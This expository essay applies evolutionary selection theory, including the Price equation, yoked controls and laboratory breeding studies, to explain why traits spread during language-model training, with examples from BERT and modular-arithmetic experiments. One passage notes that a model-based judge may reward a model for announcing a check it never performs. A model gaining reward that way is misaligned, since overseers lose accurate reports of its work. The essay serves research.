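# Selection experiments on model training: what they show about why traits spread

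## What it means for a trait to spread by selection

In selection experiments on model training, researchers control what a training process rewards or keeps, then measure which behaviours become more common. These experiments test one kind of explanation for a model's behaviour, namely that training selected it.

Suppose a language model solves maths problems and checks its working in 20% of its answers. Its developers then train it with a reward for correct final answers, and afterwards it checks its working in 28% of its answers. This rise has several possible explanations. Checking may have spread because it earned reward, since checking catches mistakes, fewer mistakes mean more reward, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. But in some of the other explanations, checking earned no reward.

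Most of the vocabulary for explaining why traits spread comes from biologists, who ask the same question about genes and bodies. A trait of a model is any measurable feature of its behaviour, such as checking its work or preferring risky bets. A trait spreads when it becomes more common, either across one model's answers or across a set of models.

### Where selection can act

A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities that it computes with billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The simplest training method that involves choosing is fine-tuning on chosen answers. Developers sample many answers from the model, keep those that a person or a program approves, and adjust the weights to make answers like those more probable.

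Selection in reinforcement learning is a matter of degree. The model produces complete answers or courses of action, called rollouts. A program or a second model gives each rollout a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-reward rollouts become more probable and low-reward ones less probable. Many algorithms first subtract the batch's average reward, so that a rollout counts as good only if its reward was above average. The result is called the rollout's "advantage estimate". In a related sense, a trait's advantage is the difference in reward, or in the chance of being kept, between answers with the trait and answers without it.

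Both methods select among one model's answers, but selection can also act on whole models. Developers save copies of the weights (checkpoints) at intervals during a training run, and they may release only the one with the best test score. A laboratory that trains a dozen models, keeps the best two and builds the next dozen from those is selecting among models, much as a breeder does with cattle. Anyone who claims that "training selected for checking" should specify whether the selection was among answers, checkpoints or separately trained models, since a trait can spread at one level and decline at another.

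### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, write it for organisms and their offspring. For rollouts and the model that comes out of training on them it reads:

Δz = Cov(w/W, z) + E(w × δ)/W

Here z is a rollout's trait value, 1 if it contains a check and 0 if it doesn't, and Δz is the change in the average of z, which is the change in the frequency of checking. A rollout's success is w, which can be measured by its reward, and W is the average success. The first term is the covariance of relative success with the trait, which is positive when rollouts with a check tend to get more reward than average. The second term is transmission, where δ is the gap between a rollout's trait value and the value it passes on to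 the next model, and E is the average of that gap over all rollouts, with more weight on the successful ones.

Suppose 20% of rollouts check and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the other 80% earn an average of 0.4. The overall average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. If each rollout counts in proportion to its reward, the share of checkers becomes 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.44, or about 27%. A filter that keeps each answer with a probability equal to its reward gives the same result. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 check, and the filter keeps about 120 of those and 320 of the others, so checkers make up 120 of the 440 kept, or 27%. The rise of 7.3 points is the covariance term. Breeders call this the selection differential, which is the mean trait value of what was kept minus the mean of everything that could have been kept.

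How much a trait's frequency rises depends on how common the trait already is. With the same rewards and a starting frequency of 1%, reweighting raises checking only to about 1.5%. If no rollout checks, reweighting can't raise the frequency at all, because a trait that never appears has no covariance with reward. This is the requirement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* that there be variation, some of it heritable.

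So far δ has been zero, meaning that the next model reproduces the reweighted frequencies exactly. Now suppose that training loses a tenth of the checking, and that 5% of what the model learns from non-checking answers comes out as checking. The new frequency is then 0.273 × 0.9 + 0.727 × 0.05, or 28.2%, roughly the figure in the opening example. Transmission has added 0.9 percentage points to the covariance term's 7.3.

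Reweighting by reward is an idealisation of reinforcement learning. A gradient update computes which small change to each weight would raise the expected reward, then moves all the weights a short way in that direction. The size of this step depends on a setting called the learning rate. Because the same weights produce every answer, a step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of answers that weren't sampled.

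Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows how reweighting connects to gradient steps. He starts with a population of alternative parameter values (for a neural network, alternative weights), each with a frequency that grows or shrinks with its performance. The covariance term then equals the slope of performance against the parameter, multiplied by the parameter's variance. As the population narrows towards a single point, the slope becomes a gradient, and the result is an update to one set of weights. He writes the general result as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ: a force f that pushes towards better performance, a metric M that rescales the push, a bias b that includes things like momentum, and noise ξ. Frank's population consists of parameter settings, not answers sampled from one setting, so his derivation supports the general likeness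 between reweighting and gradient steps but doesn't establish that a real run will reach 27%.

The comparison between model training and natural selection calls for caution. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls the Price equation tautological and Frank's law taxonomic, meaning that the law classifies the parts of an algorithm but doesn't establish whether the algorithm is a faithful model of evolution. In Grimmer's derivation, gradient descent becomes a faithful model only with added random noise of a particular form, tied to the mutation rate and to changes in the population's variance. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also needs a change to its momentum term. Biologists' reasoning about causes carries over to training more safely than their formulas for how fast a trait will spread.

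### Why the equation names no causes

The Price equation is true of every population, whatever happened in it, because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Okasha and Otsuka point out that nobody can compute its right-hand side before observing the change on the left. They also give two reasons not to read the covariance term as "the part due to selection" and the other term as "the part due to transmission".

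Two things can vary together without either causing the other. If a model checks its working mostly on easy problems, checking will covary with reward even if no check ever corrects an error.

Their other reason applies even if we call any such covariance "selection". Success appears in both terms of the equation, so changing who succeeds changes both. To find how much difference selection made, Okasha and Otsuka compare the actual population with one where all members are equally successful and everything else is the same. In the example above, if every rollout earned the same reward, checking would go from 20% to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. With the actual rewards it went to 28.2%, so selection made a difference of 6.2 points, while the covariance term was 7.3. Removing the transmission bias instead would have left checking at 27.3%, so that bias made a difference of 0.9 points. The two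 differences add up to 7.1 points, not the actual rise of 8.2, because the causes interact. When selection increases the share of checkers in the reweighted pool, there is more checking to lose and there are fewer non-checking answers from which new checking can arise.

Answers that the filter rejects pass nothing on, so it is unclear what their δ should be. Price set it to zero. Okasha and Otsuka think that for causal questions the right value is whatever those individuals would have passed on if they had left offspring. Nobody can observe this in biology, but in machine learning researchers can fine-tune a second copy of the model on the rejected answers and see what it does.

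*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) reaches a similar position from the algebra. Economists use the same split of a difference into two terms when they divide a wage gap between two groups into a part associated with different levels of education and a part associated with different pay for the same education. Evolutionary biologists following R. A. Fisher care most about the first term, while economists looking for discrimination care most about the second. Frank argues that the split becomes a causal claim only when someone treats the coefficients as effects and chooses a what-if comparison, including what to hold fixed.

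In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) objects that Okasha and Otsuka motivate the problem with hidden common causes and then set those causes aside for simplicity. Glymour also argues that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better causal account than their counterfactuals. The first objection matters more for model training, because hidden common causes, like the easy problems just mentioned, are to be expected in a training run that nobody designed as an experiment. The remedy is to intervene, which researchers can do with models.

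### Selection for and selection of

Explaining why a trait spreads requires the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of a trait and selection for it. In a 1984 passage reprinted by the blog Hodges' Model (2017), he illustrates it with his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing several discs, each with smaller holes than the disc above. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder leaves the smallest at the bottom. These are also black, since all balls of one size have the same colour. The toy has therefore selected both the small balls and the black ones, but it selects *for* smallness only. In Sober's words, "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects."

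Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait when organisms with it have higher average fitness than organisms without it. There is selection for the trait when having it makes organisms survive and reproduce better. A trait's covariance with fitness is enough to establish selection of it, but not selection for it.

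Philosophers disagree about whether the second notion makes sense for a mindless process. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that if two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot favour one over the other, so there is no fact about which it selected for. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers with one of their own examples. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and the two always occur together. Still, one can ask how an animal would fare if its heart thumped without pumping, or pumped silently. Geneticists do the equivalent for two genes that are always inherited together by disabling one, then the other, then both. There can be a fact about which trait causes success even if the process is mindless. Learning that fact requires separating the two traits, because more observations of animals whose hearts both pump and thump would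 not help.

In training, a trait can spread because it accompanies another trait that raises reward, even if it doesn't raise reward itself. For example, a model that checks its working usually also announces that it will, writes longer answers, and perhaps sounds more careful. If these traits always occur together, we can't tell from reward statistics which of them raised the reward.

Training may be easier to study than nature because researchers can sometimes inspect the selection criterion directly. When the reward comes from a short program that only compares the final answer with a stored solution, checking can earn reward only by making final answers correct more often. When a second language model judges the output, the criterion can't be inspected in this way, and the judge may reward the announcement of a check while ignoring the check itself.

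Mistakes of this kind are easy to make with whole models too. Okasha and Otsuka use an example from the biologist G. C. Williams, in which a herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow deer only because each fast deer does better. Similarly, reinforcement learning on single answers can raise both a model's score and its rate of checking over a run. Score and checking will then be correlated across checkpoints, even if nobody ever chose among them.

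### What else could make a trait spread

A trait can also spread by chance, which biologists call drift. In the pure case described by Futuyma (2004), two variants of a gene make no difference to the organism, but their frequencies still fluctuate until one takes over, perhaps a different one in another population. If a model checks its work in 20% of its answers and we draw ten at random, the share with checking has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a rise of seven points could easily be chance. With a thousand answers, the standard deviation is 1.3 points. But a larger sample reduces only the luck in sampling answers. Training has other sources of luck, such as the order of the problems, and a single run is only one of those that could have happened. Drift can appear in either term of the Price equation, since chance affects both which answers succeed and what the next model picks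 up from them.

A trait can also spread by hitchhiking, which means that it gives no advantage itself but occurs together with something that does. Sober (2010) mentions two standard ways this happens to genes. Neighbouring genes on a chromosome get inherited together, so selection for one also spreads the other, even if the other is useless or harmful. Or a single gene has two effects, one helpful and one neutral. Similarly, a language model can pick up habits that happened to go together in the text it learned from, and the same weights can serve several behaviours.

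A trait can also spread through biased transmission, in which the next model imperfectly copies what training selected and the copying errors tend in one direction. In the worked example, this alone raised checking from 20% to 22%, even though checking gave no advantage. For instance, imitating kept answers might pass on the wording of a check more reliably than the habit of finding errors. A measure that counts the wording would then show a spread that selection for checking had not produced.

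The last alternative explanation is a bias in the algorithm that turns rewards into weight changes. Suppose the algorithm divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. Each word of a long wrong answer is then penalized less than each word of a short wrong one. Long answers can therefore become more common without earning higher rewards, and so can checking, because answers that include checks are long.

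Where that last effect belongs in the Price equation depends on how w is defined. Frank (2025) defines it as whatever describes the actual change in frequency, and notes that it stops matching performance when some other process constrains the change. Under this definition, w includes the algorithm's bias, which then appears in the covariance term and looks just like selection. If w is the reward, the bias falls into the remainder along with transmission. This is a good reason to state which definition is meant, and never to take the covariance between a trait and the *weight* that training gave it as proof that the trait was *rewarded*.

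### The causal claim, stated exactly

"Checking spread because it earned reward" makes two causal claims, each with its own test. The first is that checking caused higher reward, and the second is that the higher reward caused checking to spread.

Researchers can test the first by intervening on the trait, as in a gene knockout. They take the model's rollouts, prevent the checks or cut them out, let the model finish, and compare the rewards. If the reward doesn't change, checking only occurred alongside whatever raised it.

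For the second, the claim is that intervening to change the trait's advantage, while holding everything else fixed, changes how much the trait spreads. Everything else includes the starting weights, the problems, the algorithm, the length of training and the rewards that go to other traits. Let f(a) be the average frequency of checking after training when its advantage is a, averaged over many runs that differ only by chance. If checking spread because of its advantage, f(a) is larger than f(0), and the difference is the amount of spread the advantage explains. In the worked example, f(0.2) is 28.2% and f(0) is 22%, so about six of the eight percentage points came from selection and the other two would have come anyway.

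Seeing a trait spread is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for concluding that selection acts on it. *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* (Jeler) describes a laboratory study by Candolin of a water insect whose males fight for mates. Large bodies helped males in these fights, and large front-leg segments hurt them. But big males also had big leg segments, so the two effects offset each other and segment size showed no net advantage. Selection was acting on segment size even though the trait was not spreading. Comparing f(a) with f(0) works in such cases as long as the experimenter changes only the reward for the trait itself and not the rewards for traits that occur with it.

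In a harder case from Jeler's paper, a single trait has two opposite effects. Females of the same insect preferred males with large leg segments, so the trait helped males win mates in one way and hindered them in another. A model's checks could easily be like this if the reward also penalises length, since they raise the score by correcting errors and lower it by adding words. If the two effects cancel exactly, removing the checks doesn't change the average reward, and the knockout test shows no effect. One has to test each effect separately, for example by dropping the length penalty.

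An experiment can also show that reward is able to spread a trait without showing that it did so in a given training run. If an experimenter added a reward for every check and checking became more common, that would show that reward can spread the habit under that algorithm, but not whether reward for correct answers spread it in the original run. To test that, the experimenter has to remove the advantage that checking originally had.

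Okasha and Otsuka remove selection by giving every individual the same success, which they consider the smallest change that does so. This assumes that an organism's success doesn't affect how faithfully it transmits its genes, which is realistic for organisms but fails for reinforcement learning. If every rollout in a batch gets the same reward, an algorithm that subtracts the batch average estimates an advantage of zero for each of them, and the part of the update that depends on reward vanishes, along with its side effects. The experiment would then compare training with hardly any training. Okasha and Otsuka mention another way to bring the covariance to zero, which is to keep the same successes and reassign them among individuals, but they pass over it as more complicated. It suits reinforcement learning better because the model still receives high and low rewards and its weights still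 change, while checking brings no extra reward on average.

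## How biologists test selection, and how the method reached machine learning

Biologists can decide which organisms breed, how many start a population and what kills them. They have used this control to distinguish the effects of selection from those of chance and from changes that the selecting agent itself causes.

### Resistance before exposure

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears within hours as the bacteria die. It often turns cloudy again later because a resistant variety has grown. Biologists long disagreed about where that variety came from. Some thought that contact with the virus made a few bacteria immune and that these passed the immunity to their offspring. Others thought that a few bacteria had mutated earlier and that the virus killed the rest. Testing the survivors couldn't show which explanation was right, because the survivors and their offspring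 would be resistant either way.

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, settled the question by counting the survivors in separate cultures. If every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving contact with the virus, the number of survivors should vary between cultures as counts of rare independent events do, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) about equal to the mean. If resistance instead arises by mutation while a culture grows, the number of survivors depends on when the mutation occurs. A mutation ten doublings before the test leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one just before the test leaves a single resistant bacterium. Most cultures should then contain few resistant bacteria, and a few cultures should contain a great many.

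Luria and Delbrück first checked how much their counts varied from sampling alone. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 51.4 resistant colonies and a variance of 27. When they took the ten samples from separately grown cultures instead, the mean was 62 and the variance was 3,498. In another experiment, they tested the whole of 87 cultures and found an average of 28.6 resistant bacteria per culture, but 29 cultures had none. If each bacterium had survived by independent chance, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have had no survivors. The mutation rate can also be calculated from the share of cultures with no resistant bacteria. If cultures average m mutations, a fraction e^(−m) should have none, so 29 out of 87 implies m = 1.10, or about three mutations per billion bacteria per division.

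Resistant and sensitive bacteria grew equally fast without the virus, so resistance had no advantage until the virus arrived. The counts of resistant bacteria rule out the idea that the virus induced resistance, but they don't fully fit the simple mutation model either. In nearly every experiment, they varied even more than that model predicts.

A similar question comes up when a model shows a previously unnoticed habit after reinforcement learning. Training might push every run towards the habit in the same way, or the habit might have to arise by chance in a run before reward can multiply it. In the second case, if many runs start from the same weights, the habit should be common in a few and nearly absent in most. Sampling repeatedly from one trained model would show how much of this variation comes from measurement alone, as the ten samples from one culture did.

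### Selection and chance in the same cages

Drift and selection usually act together, but an experimenter can vary the amount of drift while keeping the selecting environment the same. *An Experimental Study of Interaction between Genetic Drift and Natural Selection* (Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky, 1957) did this by tracking two variants of a fruit-fly chromosome, which differ in gene order, in twenty caged populations. Ten populations started from about 4,000 flies each and ten from only 20. After roughly a year and a half, the same variant had fallen below its starting frequency of about 50% in every cage. Its frequency ranged from about 20% to 35% in the populations with many founders and from about 16% to 47% in those with few.

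The chromosome variant's frequency fell in all twenty cages, which is evidence of selection, because chance would have raised it in some populations and lowered it in others. Drift caused the wider range of results among the populations with few founders. But these populations soon grew as large as the others, so sampling in later generations can't explain most of the difference. Twenty founding flies carry only a small sample of the species' other genes, and those genes affect how well the variant does, so chance differences among the founders changed what selection later favoured.

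Something like this could happen in training if an early chance event, such as the order of the first problems, changes which habits later earn reward. Two runs with identical reward rules could then select for different habits.

### Mice bred for running

Swallow, Carter and Garland (1998), in *Artificial Selection for Increased Wheel-Running Behavior in House Mice*, began with 224 mice from an outbred laboratory strain and divided their descendants into eight closed lines of ten families each. Every generation, they gave about 580 young mice access to a running wheel for six days and averaged each mouse's daily revolutions over the last two. In four lines they chose the male and female from each family that ran the most as parents, and in the other four they chose parents at random. After ten generations, the selected mice ran about 75% more than the controls. Females ran 8,774 revolutions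 a day against 5,077 in the control lines, and males ran 6,056 against 3,437.

Swallow and colleagues needed the control lines because running also varied with laboratory conditions. It dipped in all eight lines every fourth generation, when the measurements fell in late summer. They therefore measured the response to selection as the difference between each selected line and the average of the controls, which removes the effect of season and of anything else that affected every mouse alike.

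Mice in the same line share ancestors and a history of chance events, so they are not independent tests of selection. The statistical analysis therefore compared the gap between the selected and control groups with the differences among lines within each group. With eight lines in two groups, this comparison has six degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information about chance variation), no matter how many mice the researchers measure.

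This strictness changed a conclusion. A mouse can cover more distance by running faster or for longer. Speed rose clearly and significantly, by 60% in females and 46% in males. Time spent running rose by 12% in females and 20% in males, but the increase in females was not significant. Its test statistic was 4.23, and the usual threshold with six degrees of freedom is 5.99. If each mouse had been treated as an independent test, there would have been about 190 degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 3.9, so the same increase would have been significant.

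### Five checks

From these experiments and some related ones come five checks that apply equally to claims about model training.

1. Keep an unselected control. The control mice also bred every generation, but their running made no difference to which of them did. When developers fine-tune on chosen answers, the equivalent is to keep the same number of answers at random and train on those. A trait that spreads in this control owes its spread to transmission or to side effects of the update. In reinforcement learning the control has to go on receiving rewards that do not depend on the trait, as in psychologists' yoked controls, where one animal gets whatever rewards another has earned.

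2. Treat each line, not each individual, as one data point. A thousand answers from one trained model still come from one line, so researchers need several runs per arm, meaning per condition compared.

3. Reverse the selection. Dobzhansky and Spassky selected fruit flies in opposite directions for their response to light and to gravity. In training, one arm might reward a habit and another penalise it. An algorithm that favours long answers whatever they earn pushes both arms the same way, so the difference between them must come from elsewhere. Experimenters can also take a selected population and put it back under the old conditions. This is harder to interpret when the trait fails to return, because Joshi et al. (2003) count history, meaning ancestry and past selection, as a third influence on the outcome beside current selection and drift.

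4. Vary the strength of selection. In the mice, the chosen parents exceeded their litters' average by 0.94 standard deviations per generation, which is the selection differential. About 19% of each differential carried over to the offspring. Ten generations should therefore give 10 × 0.94 × 0.19, or about 1.8 standard deviations, and the selected lines did end up nearly two standard deviations above the controls. The response was close to a straight line when plotted against the accumulated differential. But that differential also grew with time, so a cleaner test gives different lines different strengths for the same number of generations.

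5. Separate traits that occur together. The mice did this by measurement, when speed responded more clearly than time spent running. A stronger method is to select on one trait while holding the other still. In the fruit-fly study *Tipping the scales*, biologists used artificial selection to test whether the steepness of the relation between wing size and body size could evolve without a change in average wing size, and found that it could. For a model that announces its checks and also performs them, researchers would reward the announcement alone in one arm and the working check alone in another.

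The last check matters even when a correlation looks clear, because correlations among unselected individuals can have the wrong sign. Fry (2003) discusses experiments in which biologists raise members of the same family in two environments to test for a trade-off between performance in one and performance in the other. Several factors can make the two rise together even when the trade-off exists. Likewise, longer answers may earn more reward across a model's rollouts because a certain kind of problem tends to produce both long answers and high rewards, even though lengthening any given answer would lower its reward.

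### What laboratory selection can miss

An experimenter who selects for one trait also selects for whatever else the laboratory favours. Matos, Levy and colleagues (2000), in *An Evolutionary No Man's Land*, measured the laboratory's effect on fruit flies newly brought in from the wild. The flies' fecundity around the age of reproduction rose until, after 14 generations, it matched that of a population that had entered the laboratory 24 generations earlier. Nobody had chosen parents for their fecundity. If an experimenter had been selecting these flies for heat resistance, the flies would have been adapting to the laboratory at the same time, and the two processes might have interacted.

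Matos and colleagues' letter criticized a review of laboratory selection on fruit flies that Lawrence Harshman and Ary Hoffmann had published earlier that year. The review called the selection regimes "unnatural" and suggested running experiments on long-established and newly caught populations side by side. Matos and colleagues objected that nobody could then tell what caused a difference between the two. Harshman and Hoffmann found the letter puzzling, since they had raised the problem of domestication themselves, and replied that researchers should measure how long the spurious correlations created by domestication take to fade. Neither side disputed that adapting to the laboratory is itself a form of selection. A control line kept in the same laboratory removes the average effect of this adaptation, but not any interaction between it and the selection under study.

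Fine-tuning has a comparable settling-in period. When a model is first trained with a new prompt format or grader, training may reward it for adapting to them, and its other behaviors can shift as it adapts. An experimenter who starts measuring immediately will measure that adjustment together with the response to the intended reward.

Selection also changes traits that nobody chose. In the same eight mouse lines, Garland, Morgan and colleagues (2002) studied a recessive gene variant that roughly halves the muscle of the hind legs. The variant became common in two of the four selected lines, either because it helped those mice run or because it was inherited along with something that did. Even without the variant, the other two selected lines ran far more than the controls, so high running doesn't require it.

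Such side effects needn't last. Phelan, Archer and colleagues (2003), in *Breakdown in Correlations During Laboratory Evolution. I*, compared 75 fruit-fly populations from 15 selection regimes and found that the link between long life and stress resistance broke down as laboratory evolution went on. A companion study by Archer, Phelan and colleagues (2003), *Breakdown in Correlations During Laboratory Evolution. II*, found that flies selected to survive starvation lived longer at first, but their lives grew shorter again under continued selection. A biologist who stopped early would have reported that selecting for starvation resistance also lengthens life. Researchers who look at a single training checkpoint could make the same mistake, since a habit that rises together with the rewarded one may fall later in the run.

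The most serious limit of selection experiments is that their results may hold only in the laboratory. Harshman and Hoffmann noted that similar experiments in different laboratories often gave contradictory results, and that laboratory cages may lack constraints found in nature. In *How and When Selection Experiments Might Actually be Useful*, Fuller, Baer and Travis (2005) wanted biologists to extend such experiments beyond the usual laboratory species and into well-chosen natural systems. They explain that letting a population evolve under a suspected cause can show whether that cause is *capable* of producing a lasting change. It can't show that the cause produced the change already seen in the wild. For a large language model, the closest equivalent to an experiment in nature is to repeat the original training with one advantage removed, which costs far more than an experiment on a small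 model with a planted habit.

### Whether selection is a cause at all

All of this assumes that an experimenter can apply selection, but some philosophers deny that selection is a cause. Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew made that case in *The Trials of Life* (2002), where they rejected the common picture of selection and drift as forces that act on a population as gravity and friction act on a falling body.

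1. A population changes because particular organisms live, die and reproduce, and each of these events has its own causes, such as a predator or a disease.
2. The fitness of a trait is a statistic about the organisms that have it, such as their average expected number of offspring.
3. To say that selection occurred is to say that these trait averages differed and that the population changed as they would lead one to expect. To say that drift occurred is to say that the population departed from that expectation.
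4. A statistic, or a departure from one, adds no push of its own to the events that it summarises.

Selection and drift therefore describe the result of many causes and are not causes themselves. A comparison with coin tosses makes this plausible. If ten fair coins give seven heads, the toss and the air explain how each coin landed, and we need no further force to explain why seven came up heads instead of five.

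Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber, in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution* (2005), reject the fourth premise. They adopt the view that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while other influences are held fixed. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky intervened on the number of founders, which made the final chromosome frequencies vary more. The number of founders is a property of the population, not of any one fly, so a population's properties can be causes. An experimenter can intervene on selection in the same way, by changing how much advantage a trait gives.

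A defender of the first argument can reply that the number of founders isn't drift. If "drift" means the departure from expectation, as in the third premise, the experimenters changed how large a departure was likely, and the departure itself was still an effect. I think this reply succeeds against calling the outcome a cause. But Reisman and Forber still have what an experimenter needs, which is a population-level quantity that one can change and that makes a difference.

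Nobody can change a population's fitness differences without changing what happens to individual organisms, but *Epiphenomenalism: The Do's and the Don'ts* (2007), by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, argues that this is no evidence against selection as a cause. To test whether X causes Y, one should change X while holding fixed any common cause of the two. One should not also hold fixed the smaller-scale facts that make up X, because then X cannot change. For example, nobody can raise the temperature of a gas while keeping the motion of its molecules the same, yet heat can still burst a sealed can. In the same way, selection cannot vary while every individual birth and death stays the same, so a test of selection should not require it to.

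For model training, the causal claim needs only the weaker premise that changing a trait's advantage changes how common the trait becomes. Someone who thinks "selection" merely names a statistical pattern can accept that. The second step of the original argument is also less damaging here than in biology, because a training algorithm often computes the relevant statistic. For instance, it stores the average reward of a batch in the computer's memory, and a different average would have changed the weights differently.

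### From watching training to intervening in it

In machine learning, calls for this kind of experiment came partly from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models. Researchers had mostly examined finished models, found some orderly structure and inferred that the model depended on it. *Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, 2023) compares such inferences to explaining an organ without asking how it evolved. A structure might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but did nothing later, or it might be a side effect of training that never did anything.

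Saphra advises repeating the analysis on checkpoints from the whole run. In one of Saphra's projects, text classifiers fine-tuned with different random seeds had fallen into clusters that behaved differently on new kinds of data. One cluster could have consisted of slower runs that would later join the other. The checkpoints ruled this out, because models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued. But Saphra also says that observation has limits: "Causal claims require interventions!" Saphra's example is antibiotic resistance, which biologists study by exposing bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for a natural experiment.

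Biological language can make an observation sound like a selection experiment. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. Such networks learn to place the numbers around circles. The possible circles differ in frequency, meaning how far around the circle each number lies from the one before. A randomly initialised network contains a faint trace of every circle, and after training only three to five remain. Ding and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of ten initial embeddings (the lists of values by which a network represents each number) and recorded how often each circle survived. A circle's survival rate correlated at 0.85 with the strength of its initial signal, and they called the circles with strong initial signals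 and gradients the "fittest".

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a strong initial signal causes a circle to survive, which that correlation alone couldn't show. They strengthened or weakened one circle's signal in an embedding by varying amounts, left the other circles unchanged, and trained the network. Over repeated runs, a circle with a signal far above the average almost always survived, and one far below it rarely did. This establishes that the initial signal affects whether a circle survives.

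However, they changed how much of a circle the network had at the start, not how much the circle helped it solve the task. Biologists would call this a larger founding population rather than higher fitness. The circles are also mathematically equivalent ways of solving the task, so there is no obvious reason why a surviving frequency should suit addition better than one that disappeared. The experiment supports the claim that an early lead helps a circle survive, which is different from the claim that training selected the more useful circle. Their other measure of fitness, how fast a circle's signal changed in the first few training steps, is closer to a growth rate. It also predicted survival, but they only observed it and did not manipulate it.

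The year before, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, 2023) had reported an experiment that changed how much a structure benefits a model. The experiment used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT has components called attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the others. During ordinary training, some heads come to focus on grammatically related words, for instance linking a verb to its object. This syntactic attention appears abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss (the error that training minimises), and the model's grammatical ability improves soon afterwards.

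The order of events suggests that syntactic attention makes the grammar possible, but both could follow from something else. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss from filling in hidden words. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and suppresses it, while a negative λ rewards it. The researchers trained three runs in each arm and compared them after 100,000 steps on a grammar test of whether the model prefers the acceptable sentence in each pair.

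| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss (lower is better) | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered the grammar score from 0.74 to 0.67, which supports the causal claim. Chen and colleagues call this attention necessary for grammatical ability, which is somewhat strong given that the model still scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, so the model may have lost some ordinary use of nearby words. Another run that penalised attention between equally close but unrelated words would separate the two effects.

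By the five checks, the design has a control, replicate runs and selection in both directions, although three runs per arm is few. It shows that syntactic attention becomes rarer when training penalizes it and more common when training rewards it. It doesn't establish why the structure appears in ordinary training, where no one adds a reward for it. The models with the most syntactic attention had the highest loss, and briefly suppressing it early in training slightly improved the result, though this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Both findings count against the obvious explanation, that the structure appears because it reduces the loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns earlier when they suppress syntax. If they continue the suppression well past the point where the model adopts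 this alternative, the sudden appearance of syntactic attention doesn't happen at all.

Chen and colleagues had also compared ordinary runs with different random seeds, without intervening, and found no correlation between a model's amount of syntactic attention and its capability.

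## Giving two copies the same rewards, linked and unlinked to their answers

Chen and colleagues changed what BERT's training penalized. An experimenter can instead keep the rewards and cut their link to behaviour, as psychologists do with yoked animals. Schulz (2026) did this with identical copies of a language model in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. Schulz mainly wanted to know how fast the copies would learn something new afterwards, but the experiment also tests whether the link between answer and reward determines how often a model gives an answer.

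### Yoked animals and Church's objection

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, strapped dogs into a harness and gave them 64 electric shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight, the yoked dogs, had the same panel, but pressing it did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the first group's average on that trial. The dogs with control pressed sooner and sooner, while the yoked dogs typically gave up pressing after about 30 shocks. A day later, both groups were given shocks they could escape by jumping over a barrier, as were eight dogs that had received no earlier shocks. Six of the yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials, compared with one of the dogs with no earlier shocks and none of the dogs that had had control.

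In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) say that an animal controls an outcome if the outcome's probability after some response differs from its probability without that response. If the outcome is a reward, that difference is the response's advantage. Yoking reduces the difference to zero without changing the amount of reward.

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church objected that yoking can make two groups differ even if control over the shocks or rewards has no effect. Suppose rabbits learn to blink at a tone that comes before a shock. One rabbit in each pair can avoid the shock by blinking in time, and its yoked partner gets a shock whenever the first rabbit does. Suppose also that blinking depends only on how many shocks a rabbit has had lately, and that half the rabbits need one shock in ten trials to keep blinking while the other half need five. A rabbit that can avoid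 shocks gets about as many as it needs, because it gets another shock when it stops blinking. But in a quarter of random pairs, a rabbit that needs five is yoked to one that needs one, so it blinks less. In the opposite mismatch, the yoked rabbit gets more shocks than it needs, which hardly improves its blinking. The yoked group therefore blinks less on average, and testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias.

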